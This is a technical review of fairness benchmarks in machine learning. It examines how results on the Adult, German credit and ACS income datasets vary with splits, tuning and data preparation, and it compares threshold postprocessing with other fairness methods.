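There are other reasons to keep the German dataset for modest purposes. Fabris and colleagues consider it an advantage that the data come from a real application of credit scoring, whereas Adult's income threshold does not. The dataset has no empty cells, although one savings code combines "none" with "unknown" and covers 603 of the 1,000 borrowers. It is also small enough for a student to run every method on a laptop in minutes. The 2019 release contains the same borrowers with usable labels, so there is little reason to start such work from the 1994 version.

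## How much do results change with the split, the training run and the data preparation?

German credit is so small that a researcher can repeat an experiment on it hundreds of times in an afternoon. The results will differ from run to run even if the method stays the same. Three things can cause this:

- The rows the model learns from. To isolate this effect, a researcher keeps the test set fixed and draws new training rows.
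- Randomness within training. A random forest picks random rows and columns for each tree, and a neural network starts from random weights. To isolate this, the researcher keeps the rows fixed and changes only the seed.
- Choices in preparing the data, such as deleting incomplete rows, merging categories or rescaling columns. To isolate these, the researcher keeps the same people in each part of the split and changes only the preparation.

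A new train-test split changes both the training set and the test set, so the variation in results also includes test-set sampling error, which would affect even a fixed model.

### Would another model make the same prediction?

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured how much each person's prediction depends on which rows the model is trained on. They split a dataset into training and test sets and drew 101 resamples of the training set. Each resample had as many rows as the original training set, but repeated some people and left out others (about 37% on average). They trained one model on each resample, which gave 101 predictions for every person in the test set, and repeated this for ten splits.

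Self-consistency is the probability that two models trained on different resamples give the same person the same prediction. If B₁ of the B models predict the positive label and B₀ predict the negative one, the estimate is:

Self-consistency = 1 − 2 × B₀ × B₁ / (B × (B − 1))

Suppose 90 of the 101 models predict that a man earns over $50,000 and 11 predict that he doesn't. His self-consistency is 1 − (2 × 90 × 11) / (101 × 100), or 0.80.

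| Models predicting the more common answer | Models predicting the other answer | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 90 | 11 | 0.80 |
| 87 | 14 | 0.76 |
| 70 | 31 | 0.57 |
| 51 | 50 | 0.50 |

The formula doesn't use the true label, so a person can have a self-consistency of 1 because every model makes the same mistake.

For random forests on German credit, Cooper and colleagues found an average self-consistency of 0.77, which means that two forests trained by the same procedure disagree about 23% of borrowers on average. That is more than twice the 10% of predictions that a strong fairness constraint might change. Anyone comparing a constrained forest with an unconstrained one should therefore train both on the same rows, because otherwise most of the changed predictions may come from retraining rather than the constraint.

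On COMPAS, nearly a quarter of the people in the test set had a self-consistency of about 0.5, so their predictions were little better than coin flips. On Adult, most people were above 0.9, but with random forests, men's self-consistency averaged about 0.13 lower than women's. This is probably because most women in Adult are clearly below the $50,000 threshold, while more men are close to it. With logistic regression, the difference was only 0.02.

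The random forest results also vary because training each forest involves random choices. Training a logistic regression involves almost none, so its variation comes almost entirely from the choice of rows. Cooper and colleagues had also planned to study other sources of randomness, but they changed direction when their early fairness results surprised them.

### Leaving uncertain people undecided

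Bagging, an old method, makes predictions more stable by training many models on resamples of the data and taking the majority vote. A 51 to 50 vote gives little confidence in the prediction, so Cooper and colleagues added a rule that the ensemble abstains if self-consistency is below 0.75. With 101 models, at least 87 must agree for the ensemble to make a prediction.

On Adult, a single random forest misclassified about 17% of people on average. The abstaining ensemble misclassified about 8% of the people it decided on, and the reported gap between the sexes in false negative rates fell from 6.3% to 4.1%. The ensemble left 11% of women and 28% of men undecided. The error rate among these undecided people was close to 40%.

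Most of the drop in error from 17% to 8% comes from leaving out hard cases. About 23% of people were left without a decision, and including them at a 40% error rate brings the overall error to between 15% and 16%. That is still one or two points better than a single forest, and a strong demographic parity constraint loses about that much accuracy on Adult. But a researcher could apply the constraint to the ensemble too, so the gain from bagging isn't evidence that the constraint doesn't reduce accuracy.

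A less strict version combines models into bagged groups of 51, then takes a vote among 101 such groups. It left predictions undecided for only 2% of women and 5% of men. Its error rate was 14%, and the reported false negative gap was 5.8%.

### What happened to the gap on Adult?

Cooper and colleagues define the false negative rate in the usual way, as the share of truly positive people whom a classifier predicts negative. In their tables, however, each group's false positive and false negative rates add up to its error rate. For women and a single forest, rates of 3.7% and 5.3% add up to an error rate of 9.0%. This makes sense only if both rates are shares of all women. Women will nearly always have a low false negative rate on that measure, because so few of them earn over $50,000.

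The usual error rates can be calculated from the same tables, which imply that 11.4% of women and 31.7% of men in the test data are high earners. These shares match the known base rates for this version of Adult. False negatives make up 5.3% of all women in the test data, and dividing this by 11.4% gives a false negative rate of 46% for women.

| Model | Undecided women, men | Reported gap, before → after abstaining | High earners missed before (women, men) | High earners missed after (women, men) | Recalculated gap |
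|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2%, 4% | 6.7 → 6.5 points | 48%, 38% | 50%, 39% | 10 → 11 points |
| Decision tree | 18%, 38% | 6.1 → 3.4 points | 44%, 35% | 40%, 24% | 9 → 16 points |
| Random forest | 11%, 28% | 6.3 → 4.1 points | 46%, 37% | 46%, 29% | 10 → 17 points |

Recalculating the false negative rates by the usual definition reverses the finding. In the published figures, men have the higher rate and abstaining narrows the gap. In the recalculated figures, the models miss high-earning women more often than high-earning men, and abstaining widens the gap for trees and forests. The gap before abstaining, about 10 points, is consistent with the equal opportunity gaps of 8 to 15 points that the 2026 studies measured on Adult.

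The forests left about 41% of high earners of each sex undecided. Among the high-earning men they did decide on, the miss rate fell from 37% to 29%, but among the women it stayed at 46%. Many of the mistakes about high-earning women are therefore ones that nearly every model makes, so averaging over more models can't remove them.

### Does most unfairness disappear?

Cooper and colleagues also ran the same procedure on COMPAS, German credit, Taiwanese credit card data, US mortgage applications and newer census data from California. In almost every case, they found small differences in error rates between groups before applying any fairness method. The two exceptions were Adult and, with sex as the protected attribute, predicting from the California data whether someone has a job. Cooper and colleagues conclude that variation between models has made earlier findings of unfairness unreliable,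 and that fairness methods are often unnecessary on these benchmarks.

The conclusion applies only to error rates. Demographic parity gaps come mostly from differences that every model learns, so averaging doesn't remove them. On Adult, the average random forest predicted a positive outcome for 29.8% of men and 9.8% of women, a gap of 20 points. With abstention, the gap was still 17 points. On COMPAS, abstention widened the racial gap in forests' predictions from 13 to 24 points.

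The mortgage data is a harder test because sampling error is small. Cooper and colleagues used 2017 applications, 244,107 from New York and 576,978 from Texas, and trained models to predict whether the lender approved each one. For random forests in New York, they report a false negative gap of only 0.7 points between Hispanic applicants and others. The gap rose to 1.1 points with abstention and 2.2 points with the gentler version of abstention.

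In Texas, logistic regression approved 64.7% of Hispanic applicants and 78.0% of others. The reported false negative gap was 4.0 points, but the recalculated gap is about 7 points. Among applicants whom lenders had approved, the average model refused 17% of Hispanic applicants and 10% of others. Abstention hardly changed either rate. With random forests, abstention reduced the recalculated gap from 3.5 points to 1.5, but the ensemble left 32% of Hispanic applicants and 26% of others undecided.

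When a classifier abstains, the lender would have to pass the application to a loan officer or ask for more documents, and the fairness of the whole process would depend on that step. Cooper and colleagues argue that it may be better to abstain more often for one group than to give that group more arbitrary decisions. That is reasonable, but a study of the whole process would have to count the later decisions too. If the classifier's gap shrinks because the difficult cases are now decided elsewhere, it isn't clear that anyone is being treated more equally.

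Another problem with averaging over models is that an institution usually deploys only one. Among the 1,010 random forests trained on COMPAS, one wrongly predicted that 20.1% of non-white defendants and 10.1% of white defendants would reoffend. Another wrongly predicted this for 17.4% of non-white defendants and 21.2% of white defendants. The average rates over all the forests are much closer to equal, but defendants judged by the first forest would still be subject to its unequal error rates.

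These are extreme cases, and some of the difference comes from the test data. The three forests with the largest gaps of this kind against non-white defendants all came from the same split, which suggests that the gaps depended heavily on which people were in it. Cooper and colleagues also propose deploying the ensemble itself, which does make the gap more predictable. Their proposal is less convincing as a criticism of earlier papers, because a large gap reported for one model may be correct for that model.

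### A million models trained on 690 borrowers

For German credit, Cooper and colleagues used the corrected release and dropped the 310 borrowers whose sex is unclear from the dataset's coding. Among the remaining 598 men and 92 women, sex is still confounded with marital status.

The first results were unstable, so the researchers trained 1,001 random forests on each of 1,000 splits. The average error rate was 28.8% for women and 27.9% for men, with standard deviations across splits of 6.4 and 2.3 percentage points, respectively. The researchers describe the groups as statistically equal but also say that the task has too few people to generalise reliably.

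The second statement is safer. Training more forests gives a more precise average for these 690 borrowers, but it doesn't add any women to the data. For any one model, an error rate measured on 92 women has a margin of error of about ±9 points. The results are compatible with both equal treatment and a gap of several points in either direction.

The average forest was no more accurate than the constant predictor. It misclassified 28% of borrowers, and approving all 690 would have misclassified 27.7%.

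With decision trees, the abstaining ensemble left 65% of both sexes undecided. Of the borrowers it did decide on, it approved 99.6% of women and 97.7% of men, with an error rate of just under 10% for each group. The ensemble approved nearly everyone it was sure about, so this result can look fair and accurate without showing that the ensemble can tell good borrowers from bad ones. Even a classifier that approves everyone satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds.

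### Can results be stable when predictions aren't?

Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2022), in *Through the Data Management Lens*, seem to disagree with the findings above. They compared 18 versions of 13 fairness methods and ran each version ten times on Adult, training on a random two-thirds of the rows each time. Accuracy and the fairness measures varied little from run to run for most methods. The main exception was Hardt and colleagues' postprocessing method, whose precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) varied more.

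The two studies' results on Adult are compatible because Islam and colleagues measured totals for groups, while self-consistency measures whether each person gets the same prediction from different models. Suppose two models disagree about 1,600 of the 16,281 people in the test set, and each is right about 800 of them. The models have the same accuracy, and if the disagreements also balance out within each sex, they have the same gaps between the sexes. Yet 1,600 people would have received a different prediction from the other model.

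Cooper and colleagues also found that group totals on Adult varied little, with standard deviations across splits mostly between 0.1 and 0.5 points. This is partly because they averaged 101 models within each split, but studies that trained single models have found similarly small variation. In the 2025 and 2026 experiments described earlier, the standard deviation of a model's accuracy on Adult was between 0.2 and 0.4 points over 20 splits.

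Islam and colleagues also varied the size of the Adult training set from 100 to 36,000 rows. Most methods gave stable results with 1,000 rows or more. This is further evidence that group totals on Adult don't depend much on which people are in the training set.

They add that the results over different splits were similar on their other datasets, including German credit. Here the studies do conflict, and the evidence favours Cooper and colleagues. Accuracy on German credit varied by 2.3 points across splits in the 2025 experiments, eleven times as much as on Adult, and results for a group of 92 women will vary even more. A single "±" for a method is therefore of little use unless the dataset is also given.

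The word "stability" has another meaning in some recent work. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, keep the classifier fixed and change the proportions of the groups. If the classifier gives a positive prediction to a share r₀ of one group and r₁ of the other, and the second group makes up a share π of the population, then:

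Overall positive rate = r₀ + π × (r₁ − r₀)

As one group's share of the population, π, goes from 0 to 1, the overall rate of positive predictions changes by exactly the demographic parity gap. If a classifier satisfies demographic parity, this rate stays the same whatever the mix of groups, but retraining the classifier could still change the predictions for a quarter of the people.

### How much of the variation comes from poor tuning?

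In 2019, Friedler and colleagues reported that the accuracy and fairness achieved by fairness methods varied a lot between train-test splits. In *FairPrep* (2019), Schelter, He and colleagues examined the code behind that study and found several weaknesses. Friedler and colleagues had tuned the fairness methods but left the ordinary classifiers at their default settings. They had also chosen the best settings using the test set, and they had not fixed the random seeds, so nobody could reproduce the splits exactly.

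Schelter and colleagues tested logistic regression and decision trees on German credit, each with default settings and with settings tuned by cross-validation on the training data. They combined these models with fairness methods that change the data before training or the predictions afterwards, and used 16 seeds, for 1,344 runs in total. In many cases, tuning made the models more accurate and their fairness results less variable. They suggest that a lack of tuning may explain the variation Friedler and colleagues found.

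Tuning probably explains some of the variation. But each test set had only 200 borrowers, so an accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of ±6 points regardless of tuning. Tuning also didn't help in every case, and the experiment doesn't show how much it would matter on Adult, where results already vary much less.

If a researcher tunes the constrained classifier more thoroughly than the unconstrained one, the accuracy cost will look too small, as probably happened with FairRF. Repeating the experiment on 100 splits would not reveal this, because the tuning would be unequal on every split.

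### How much depends on preparing the data?

Some data preparation choices greatly affect one model and have no effect on another. Schelter and colleagues tested whether rescaling numerical columns mattered on Ricci, a dataset of 118 firefighters' promotion exams. Without rescaling, their logistic regression often classified fewer than half of the people correctly. Decision trees gave the same results either way, because they only compare each value with a cut-off.

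Deleting incomplete rows from Adult could affect comparisons by race, because the native country entry is missing four times as often for non-white people as for white people. In 530 runs, Schelter and colleagues compared deleting these rows with filling in the missing entries. The classifiers were more accurate on the incomplete rows than on the complete ones, probably because the incomplete rows include few high earners. Keeping the incomplete rows made no significant difference to the ratio of positive rates between white and non-white people, so the usual deletion seems fairly harmless for this measure.

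Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, found a case where preparation changed the results much more. They examined nine papers that used Bank, a dataset about telephone marketing by a Portuguese bank, and that had prepared it in seven different ways. The preparations differed in which of two versions of the file they used, whether the protected attribute was age, job or marital status, and how they divided people by age. The researchers trained 13 models on each of the seven preparations and ranked the models, averaging over ten splits.

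Rankings by predictive performance were similar across versions, with an average correlation of 0.75. Rankings by how closely models met equalized odds had an average correlation of only 0.04, so a model's fairness rank in one version was almost useless for predicting its fairness rank in another. In one example, the second-best model under one preparation was the second-worst under another.

This probably overstates the effect of small technical choices. Changing the protected attribute changes which kind of fairness is measured, since a model that treats age groups equally may not treat married and single people equally. Sampling error also makes fairness rankings noisier than performance rankings. Still, all nine papers would list the dataset as "Bank", and a reader could easily assume their results were comparable.

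The same thing happens with Adult and German credit. *FFB* (2023), a benchmark of fairness methods, points out that published accuracies on both datasets differ between papers partly because of small differences in preparation and splitting. The accuracy costs differ too. Here are the costs on Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, calculated from the cross-validation results of Islam and colleagues, next to those from the 2026 studies. The 2022 figures are rounded to whole points.

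| Method | Constraint | Accuracy cost, 2022 | Accuracy cost, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponentiated gradient | Demographic parity | 4 points | 1.9 points |
| Exponentiated gradient | Equalized odds | 3 points | 1.4 points |
| Postprocessing | Equalized odds | 6 points | 2.3 points |
| Reject option | Demographic parity | 8 points | 7.3 points |

Of the two results for exponentiated gradient with demographic parity, one shows about twice the accuracy loss of the other, a difference of 2 points. The losses should be close, because both started from logistic regression with an accuracy of about 84% and ended with a similar gap (about 1.7 points in 2022, estimated from the published precision, recall and ratio of positive rates, and 1.8 in 2026). Results vary between splits by only a few tenths of a point, which can't explain the difference, but the columns, the software or the tuning could.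 Until someone runs both versions side by side, the accuracy loss from nearly closing this gap on Adult with this method is better given as 2 to 4 points than as 1.9.

Readers often can't trace such differences. Simson and colleagues checked 280 experiments in 142 papers, most of them published by 2021. Of the 262 experiments that involved a prediction task, 16% didn't give enough information to identify what the model predicted, and 9% didn't give enough to identify the protected attribute. Half didn't state the input columns or left readers to guess them. Source code was available for only 39% of the 280 experiments. A smaller check of papers from 2023 found similar gaps.

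## Do the findings hold on larger and newer data?

Results on Adult are hard to trace partly because every team prepares the file differently. In 2021, Ding and colleagues published a study of Adult's income threshold and released five new prediction tasks. The tasks use data from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year and which people must answer by law. The Python package folktables downloads the survey files and builds the same rows for every user.

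| Task | What the model predicts | People included | Rows, 2018 | Constant predictor | Boosted trees | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Income above $50,000 | Over 16, working, income of at least $100 | 1,599,229 | 63.1% | 79.7% | 16.6 points |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Public health insurance | Under 65, income below $30,000 | 1,127,446 | 70.2% | 78.5% | 8.3 points |
| ACSMobility | Same address as a year ago | Aged 18 to 35 | 620,937 | 73.6% | 75.7% | 2.1 points |
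| ACSEmployment | Has a job | Aged 16 to 90 | 2,320,013 | 56.7% | 78.5% | 21.8 points |
| ACSTravelTime | Commute over 20 minutes | Employed, over 16 | 1,428,642 | 56.3% | 65.0% | 8.7 points |

A later version of the paper gives higher row counts for four of the tasks, including 3.2 million for ACSEmployment. The last column shows the most accuracy these models could lose by closing a gap. On ACSMobility that is only 2.1 points, so a constraint can't cause a large loss on that task. The maximum loss on ACSIncome is nearly twice that on Adult.

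Sampling error is hardly a problem with ACSIncome. Holding out a fifth of the data gives a test set of about 320,000 people. If a constraint changes 10% of the predictions, a researcher can reliably detect an accuracy loss as small as 0.16 percentage points, compared with 0.7 on Adult. The true margins of error are probably a little wider than calculated, because the survey samples households and a random split can put a husband in the training set and his wife in the test set.

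### What ACSIncome repairs and what it keeps

ACSIncome avoids some of Adult's faults. Its label is based on each person's own total income, whereas Adult's may combine the incomes of two spouses. It has no capital gains columns that could reveal the label. Husbands and wives share one code in the relationship column, so that column doesn't reveal a married person's sex as it does in Adult. The copy described in Fairlearn's *ACSIncome* also keeps income in dollars, so researchers can set any threshold.

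By default, though, the threshold is still $50,000, which Ding and colleagues kept so that the dataset could replace Adult. About 37% of people are above it, compared with 24% in Adult, largely because incomes rose between 1994 and 2018. The threshold is less extreme than in Adult but just as arbitrary, and no institution bases decisions on it. According to their datasheet, respondents report their own answers, and estimates for the US population require the survey weights. The data covers only the United States and Puerto Rico.

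### How much do costs vary between places and years?

Ding and colleagues trained boosted trees on ACSIncome and tried to equalize the rates of positive predictions for white and Black people. They tried this with a single national classifier and with a separate classifier for each state, combining the states' results. Each cell below gives the accuracy, followed by the white rate minus the Black rate.

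| Method | One national classifier | One classifier per state |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 81.7%, gap 17.7 points | 82.8%, gap 16.9 points |
| Prototype method of Zemel and colleagues | 78.7%, gap 16.6 points | 79.4%, gap 14.0 points |
| Group thresholds | 79.2%, gap 0.3 points | 80.2%, gap −0.6 points |

In the national data, group thresholds closed the whole racial gap and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. On Adult, closing nearly four-fifths of the gap had appeared to lower accuracy by 0.1 points. The two results don't conflict, because the Adult figure compares white people with everyone else and starts from a smaller gap. But anyone who had used the Adult figure to predict the loss of accuracy from racial parity on newer income data would have greatly underestimated it.

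The prototype method reduced accuracy more than the thresholds did and barely changed the gap. Ding and colleagues ran it with settings from a software tutorial on Adult, so these results may be due more to the settings than to the method.

Group thresholds lowered accuracy by less than 1 point in some states and by nearly 5 in others. For a state with an average-sized test set, about 6,300 people, the margin of error on this loss is roughly ±0.8 points, so chance can't explain most of the range. Chance may explain some of the variation among the smallest states.

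Ding and colleagues found that a classifier that satisfied demographic parity in the state where it was trained often violated it in other states, where its accuracy could also rise or fall. Results varied less over time. When they trained models on 2014 data and tested them on each year up to 2018, accuracy fell slightly and the demographic parity gap hardly changed, with or without a fairness constraint.

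The stability of the demographic parity gap is not very surprising, because the gap depends only on the predictions, and those depend only on columns such as age and occupation, which change slowly across a population. Rising incomes can make more of the predictions wrong without changing the gap. The equal opportunity gap was also stable, but this explanation doesn't cover it because equal opportunity uses the true labels. Four years is a short test, and it doesn't show whether either gap would stay stable through a shock such as a recession.

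### Does more data shrink the gap?

On the rebuilt version of Adult, boosted trees correctly identified a larger share of white high earners than of Black high earners, a gap of 11.5 percentage points. On ACSIncome, which has about 32 times as many people, they identified 66.5% of white high earners and 51.7% of Black high earners. Both rates were higher than on Adult, but the gap was wider, at 14.8 points.

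Ding and colleagues contrast this with face recognition, where a company greatly reduced its errors on darker-skinned women by training on more diverse photographs. A clear photograph nearly always contains enough information to get the answer right, so with enough examples the errors can approach zero for everyone. But two people with the same age, job, education and hours can have quite different incomes, so some errors will remain however many rows the model is trained on. These errors tend to fall unevenly across groups whose base rates differ.

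The comparison shows that a larger and newer dataset can have a larger gap, but it doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the survey, the columns and the position of the threshold also changed. Training the same model on 50,000 rows of ACSIncome, then on 500,000, and measuring the gap on the same test set would isolate that effect better.

### Two unfair comparisons, and a way to undo them

With this much data, researchers can test which method closes a gap with the least loss of accuracy. Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons often put postprocessing at an unfair disadvantage in two ways.

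Researchers usually made postprocessing equalize the groups' error rates exactly, while the methods they compared it with left some difference. Those methods looked more accurate partly because they equalized the error rates less. The setting r described earlier makes the comparison fair by applying the same limit on the difference in either error rate to every method.

The other problem is that the methods being compared may use different base models. If a new method builds on boosted trees and the thresholds are applied to a logistic regression's scores, the new method may win only because boosted trees predict better. Cruz and Hardt address this with "unprocessing", which takes the scores of a model trained under a fairness constraint and chooses the threshold for each group that gives the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. The resulting accuracy shows how good the underlying scores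 are.

Here is an invented model, trained under a constraint, which gives the positive label to everyone who scores above 0.5.

| Group | Score | People | Truly positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.80 | 40 | 36 |
| Men | 0.45 | 10 | 6 |
| Men | 0.20 | 50 | 3 |
| Women | 0.80 | 13 | 12 |
| Women | 0.55 | 10 | 4 |
| Women | 0.20 | 77 | 4 |

The true positive rate is 80% for both sexes (36 of 45 men and 16 of 20 women). The false positive rate is 7.3% for men and 8.8% for women, so the largest difference between the sexes in either rate is 1.5 points. The model is right about 176 of the 200 people, or 88%.

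Under the constraint, all ten men with a score of 0.45 get the negative label, though six are truly positive, and all ten women with a score of 0.55 get the positive label, though only four are truly positive. To unprocess the model, a researcher lowers the men's threshold to 0.4 and raises the women's to 0.6. Each change corrects a net two decisions. Accuracy rises to 90%, and the true positive rates move apart to 93% for men and 60% for women.

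Suppose the model's inventors had compared it with group thresholds on a logistic regression.

| Classifier | Largest difference in error rates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| New method, as published | 1.5 points | 88% |
| Thresholds on logistic regression, as published | 0 points | 85% |
| Thresholds on logistic regression, same slack | 1.5 points | 86% |
| Logistic regression, no constraint | Any | 88% |
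| New method, unprocessed | Any | 90% |
| Thresholds on the new method's own scores | 1.5 points | At least 88% |

The published advantage was 3 points, one from the extra slack and two from better scores. With the same slack and scores, thresholds do at least as well as the new method, because 0.5 for both groups is one of the available threshold pairs.

### Eleven thousand models

Cruz and Hardt started with logistic regression, random forests, neural networks and boosted trees. They used each alone and combined it with fairness methods where the software allowed, which gave 20 combinations:

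- each of the four models alone (4);
- each with the prototype method (4);
- each with a correlation remover, which strips out of the columns whatever is linearly related to the protected attribute (4);
- each with exponentiated gradient (4);
- all but the neural network with grid search, the simpler alternative that Agarwal and colleagues had offered (3);
- FairGBM, a version of boosted trees with the constraint built in (1).

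They trained every combination with 50 random settings, or 1,000 models per experiment. There were 11 experiments. Five covered the ACS tasks with four racial groups, five repeated them with only white and Black people, and one used a US survey of medical spending, MEPS, with 49,075 rows. For each experiment they did the following:

1. Train the 1,000 models on one part of the data.
2. Unprocess all of them on a second part, and keep the single most accurate one.
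3. Choose group thresholds for that one model at every level of r, in steps of 1 point.
4. Compare the resulting curve with all 1,000 original models on a third part.

In all 11 experiments, the curve from that one model matched or beat every other model at every level of r, within 95% intervals. Of the other methods, exponentiated gradient and FairGBM came closest. The prototype method reached small differences in error rates only by losing a lot of accuracy.

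Some of this follows from the construction. As in the example, thresholds on a method's own scores can't do worse than the method on the data used to choose them. The main finding is that one model was enough, which the construction doesn't guarantee. The most accurate model without a constraint may not be the best under a tight one, and theorists have built cases where it isn't. But there is reason to expect it to be on census data, because group thresholds are close to the best possible classifier when a model's scores are close to the true probabilities, and well-tuned boosted trees probably produce such scores on this kind of data.

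Other fairness methods can still be useful despite this result. With four racial groups, the most accurate unprocessed model was an ordinary boosted-tree model on ACSIncome and ACSPublicCoverage, but one trained with the correlation remover on ACSTravelTime and ACSEmployment, and one trained with grid search on ACSMobility. On those three tasks, the fairness methods produced slightly better scores, perhaps because some of them use far more computing time, but they didn't provide a better way to close the gap.

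### What follows for rankings on Adult

Most of the Adult comparisons described earlier lack one or both corrections. For example, FairRF had better settings than its baseline, and the methods left gaps of very different sizes. Postprocessing, which usually aims at exact equality, appeared to lose a lot of accuracy. Any ranking from these comparisons could change once the methods use the same scores and are allowed the same slack.

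Cruz and Hardt didn't test Adult. The nearest substitute is MEPS, which has almost the same number of rows and a test set of 15,675 people. Thresholds matched or beat every other method on MEPS too, but the confidence intervals were wide, so one test set would probably not be enough to separate the better methods on Adult.

Cruz and Hardt's finding is limited to tables of survey answers and to equalizing error rates. They did not test images or text, or equalize rates of positive predictions. The thresholds also require knowing each person's group at the moment of decision. *Post-processing fairness with minimal changes* (2024) calls this unrealistic in many settings and instead trains a model that rescales each score without taking the person's group as input. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) derives separate rules for classifiers that take the group as input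 and classifiers that don't.

Adjusting thresholds also works better for yes-or-no decisions than for scores. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) tested ten methods, including the software that Cruz and Hardt released, on the ACS tasks. For yes-or-no decisions on ACSPublicCoverage, that software met tight demographic parity limits that most other methods never reached. At the tightest limit on several attributes, its accuracy was 77.5%, compared with 78.8% for an unconstrained model. But when the output had to be a score, its chance of scoring a truly positive person above a truly negative one fell from 81% to about 70%, while that chance barely fell for the best methods trained under a constraint.

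Later work mostly supports thresholds but does not settle the matter. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) found postprocessing the most reliable stage for models trained on synthetic data made to protect privacy. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) combined constrained training with postprocessing on ACSIncome and another dataset, and generally got results between those of the two methods used alone.

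Group thresholds can still give poor results when some groups are very small or when the thresholds are chosen on the model's training data. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied group thresholds to a sample of ACSIncome, and the demographic parity gap between the most and least favoured racial groups rose from 30.2 to 37.3 points. The test set of 20,000 included only five Alaska Natives. Among groups with at least 30 people, the gap fell from 30.2 to 7.8 points. In data on secondary-school students, thresholds for a random forest widened the gap when Narla chose them on the forest's training rows, but nearly removed it when they were chosen on other rows.

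### When does fairness cost almost nothing?

The best-known evidence for very small accuracy losses comes from public agencies with limited places to offer. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) studied four cases of this kind, three of them from projects with governments.

| Setting | Who or what gets help | Groups compared | p-value for the change in precision |
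|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson County, Kansas | 500 people at risk of returning to jail, for mental health outreach | White and non-white people | 0.84 |
| San Jose, California | Apartment buildings likely to have serious safety violations | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods | 0.47 |
| El Salvador | 10,000 students at risk of dropping out | Students old for their grade and others | 0.71 |
| DonorsChoose, a US charity | 1,000 school projects at risk of going unfunded | Poorer and other schools | 0.83 |

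Rodolfa and colleagues measured precision, the share of those selected who were at risk, and compared groups by true positive rate, the share of at-risk people who were selected. Without adjustment, the Kansas models' true positive rates were at least 50% higher for white people than for non-white people. They then set a separate threshold for each group, keeping the total number selected the same, and tested the thresholds on people from a later period. The disparities shrank greatly, and precision never changed by more than 1 percentage point.

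The fixed number of places helps explain this. On Adult, a constrained model can label more people positive overall, and reversing a decision loses |2p − 1| of a correct decision on average. With 500 places, a constrained model can only swap one person for another, which loses the difference between their probabilities. Replacing someone at 0.50 with someone at 0.48 loses 0.02 of a correct choice, so fifty such swaps would lose one correct choice, or 0.2 points of precision. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, and expect larger losses where resources are less scarce or where a model predicts much worse for one group. In Kansas, they varied the number of places and still found no visible loss.

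The p-values are weaker evidence than the small changes, because a real loss of a point or two would be hard to detect in a list of 500 people. The tests also used historical records, so they don't show what happened to people after an agency adopted the adjusted list.

Accuracy losses on other datasets range widely. Defrance and colleagues found that, with only two groups, several methods met strict demographic parity limits on ACSPublicCoverage with no measurable loss. Where error-rate gaps are already small, as in some of the mortgage results discussed earlier, there is little to correct, so little accuracy is lost. At the other extreme, Narla reports a loss of 15.9 points for boosted trees on law school data, but the software was also set to maximise balanced accuracy instead of accuracy. Narla acknowledges that the figure mixes the effects of the two changes, so it can't be attributed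 to the fairness constraint alone.

The loss of accuracy may sometimes come from the labels. Defrance and colleagues used records of 856 students with two labels each, the student's actual result and a human prediction, which they treat as more biased. They trained models on the human predictions. Fairer models were less accurate when judged against those predictions but more accurate when judged against the actual results. The methods that looked best against the predictions did worse against the actual results. This is one small dataset, but it allows a rare direct check that Adult and German credit can't provide, since each has only one label per person.

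### Should researchers keep using the old datasets?

The main argument for keeping Adult and German credit is that they allow comparison with earlier work. Hundreds of papers report results on Adult, and a new method tested only on ACSIncome can't be compared with those results. Cooper's thesis, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), includes Adult, COMPAS and German credit because it considers them a "de facto benchmark", and it also uses three of the ACS tasks.

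Small datasets also need less computing time. Cruz and Hardt used 31 hours of processor time to train 1,000 models on MEPS, which is about as large as Adult. Their main experiment on the ACS tasks took 10,528 hours for 5,000 models, or 68 times as long per model. Small datasets are also useful for a first check. A method that crashes on Adult, or loses more accuracy than the constant predictor would, needs fixing before anyone uses a month of computing time on it.

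However, the rankings may not carry over to other data. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) tested seven fairness methods and an unconstrained baseline on 44 datasets. Using different protected attributes gave 136 scenarios, and running all eight on five splits of each scenario gave 5,440 models. Many methods changed a score by 0.01 or less. No method was consistently best, and the order changed considerably between scenarios. One of the strongest predictors of how each method would do was how easily the other columns reveal the protected attribute. Adult is unusual in this respect because its "Husband" and "Wife" codes reveal sex.

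This means that a win on Adult is poor evidence of a win elsewhere, but it doesn't refute Cruz and Hardt, whose winning method was also among the seven. Simson and colleagues scored accuracy and fairness separately and didn't relax the fairness constraint equally for each method, which may be one reason their rankings were so unstable. German credit is even less useful as a benchmark, and Cruz and Hardt left it out because of its size, age and coding errors.

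Researchers who want fast experiments can draw 50,000 rows from ACSIncome or use a single state. This is nearly as fast as using Adult, with clearer labels and the option of testing the final version on the full dataset. The remaining reason to use Adult is comparability with earlier results, which is worth less than it seems when papers delete different rows and leave different gaps between groups. Researchers can still report results on Adult alongside newer data, but relying on it alone is now hard to defend. There is also a risk that researchers will all tune their methods on ACSIncome, another American income task, as they did on Adult.

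### What should a new experiment report?

Defrance and colleagues ask researchers to state when a method acts and when it needs the protected attribute, how they formed the groups, which fairness measure they used, and whether the output is a decision or a score. They fix the permitted gap first and then report the best performance within it. The choice of groups alone can change the measured gap. On ACSPublicCoverage, the same unconstrained model had a group whose average score was 4.6% away from the overall average with two groups, 17% away with several attributes taken one at a time, and 48% away with the attributes combined.

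Any new method should have to beat the baseline from Cruz and Hardt, which sets a separate threshold for each group on the most accurate scores available. Narla's results are a reason to report the size of the smallest group and each group's rate of positive predictions. In one of his lending datasets, thresholds equalized income groups by predicting default for about 40% of borrowers in each, twice the true rate, which would not have been visible from a single fairness figure.

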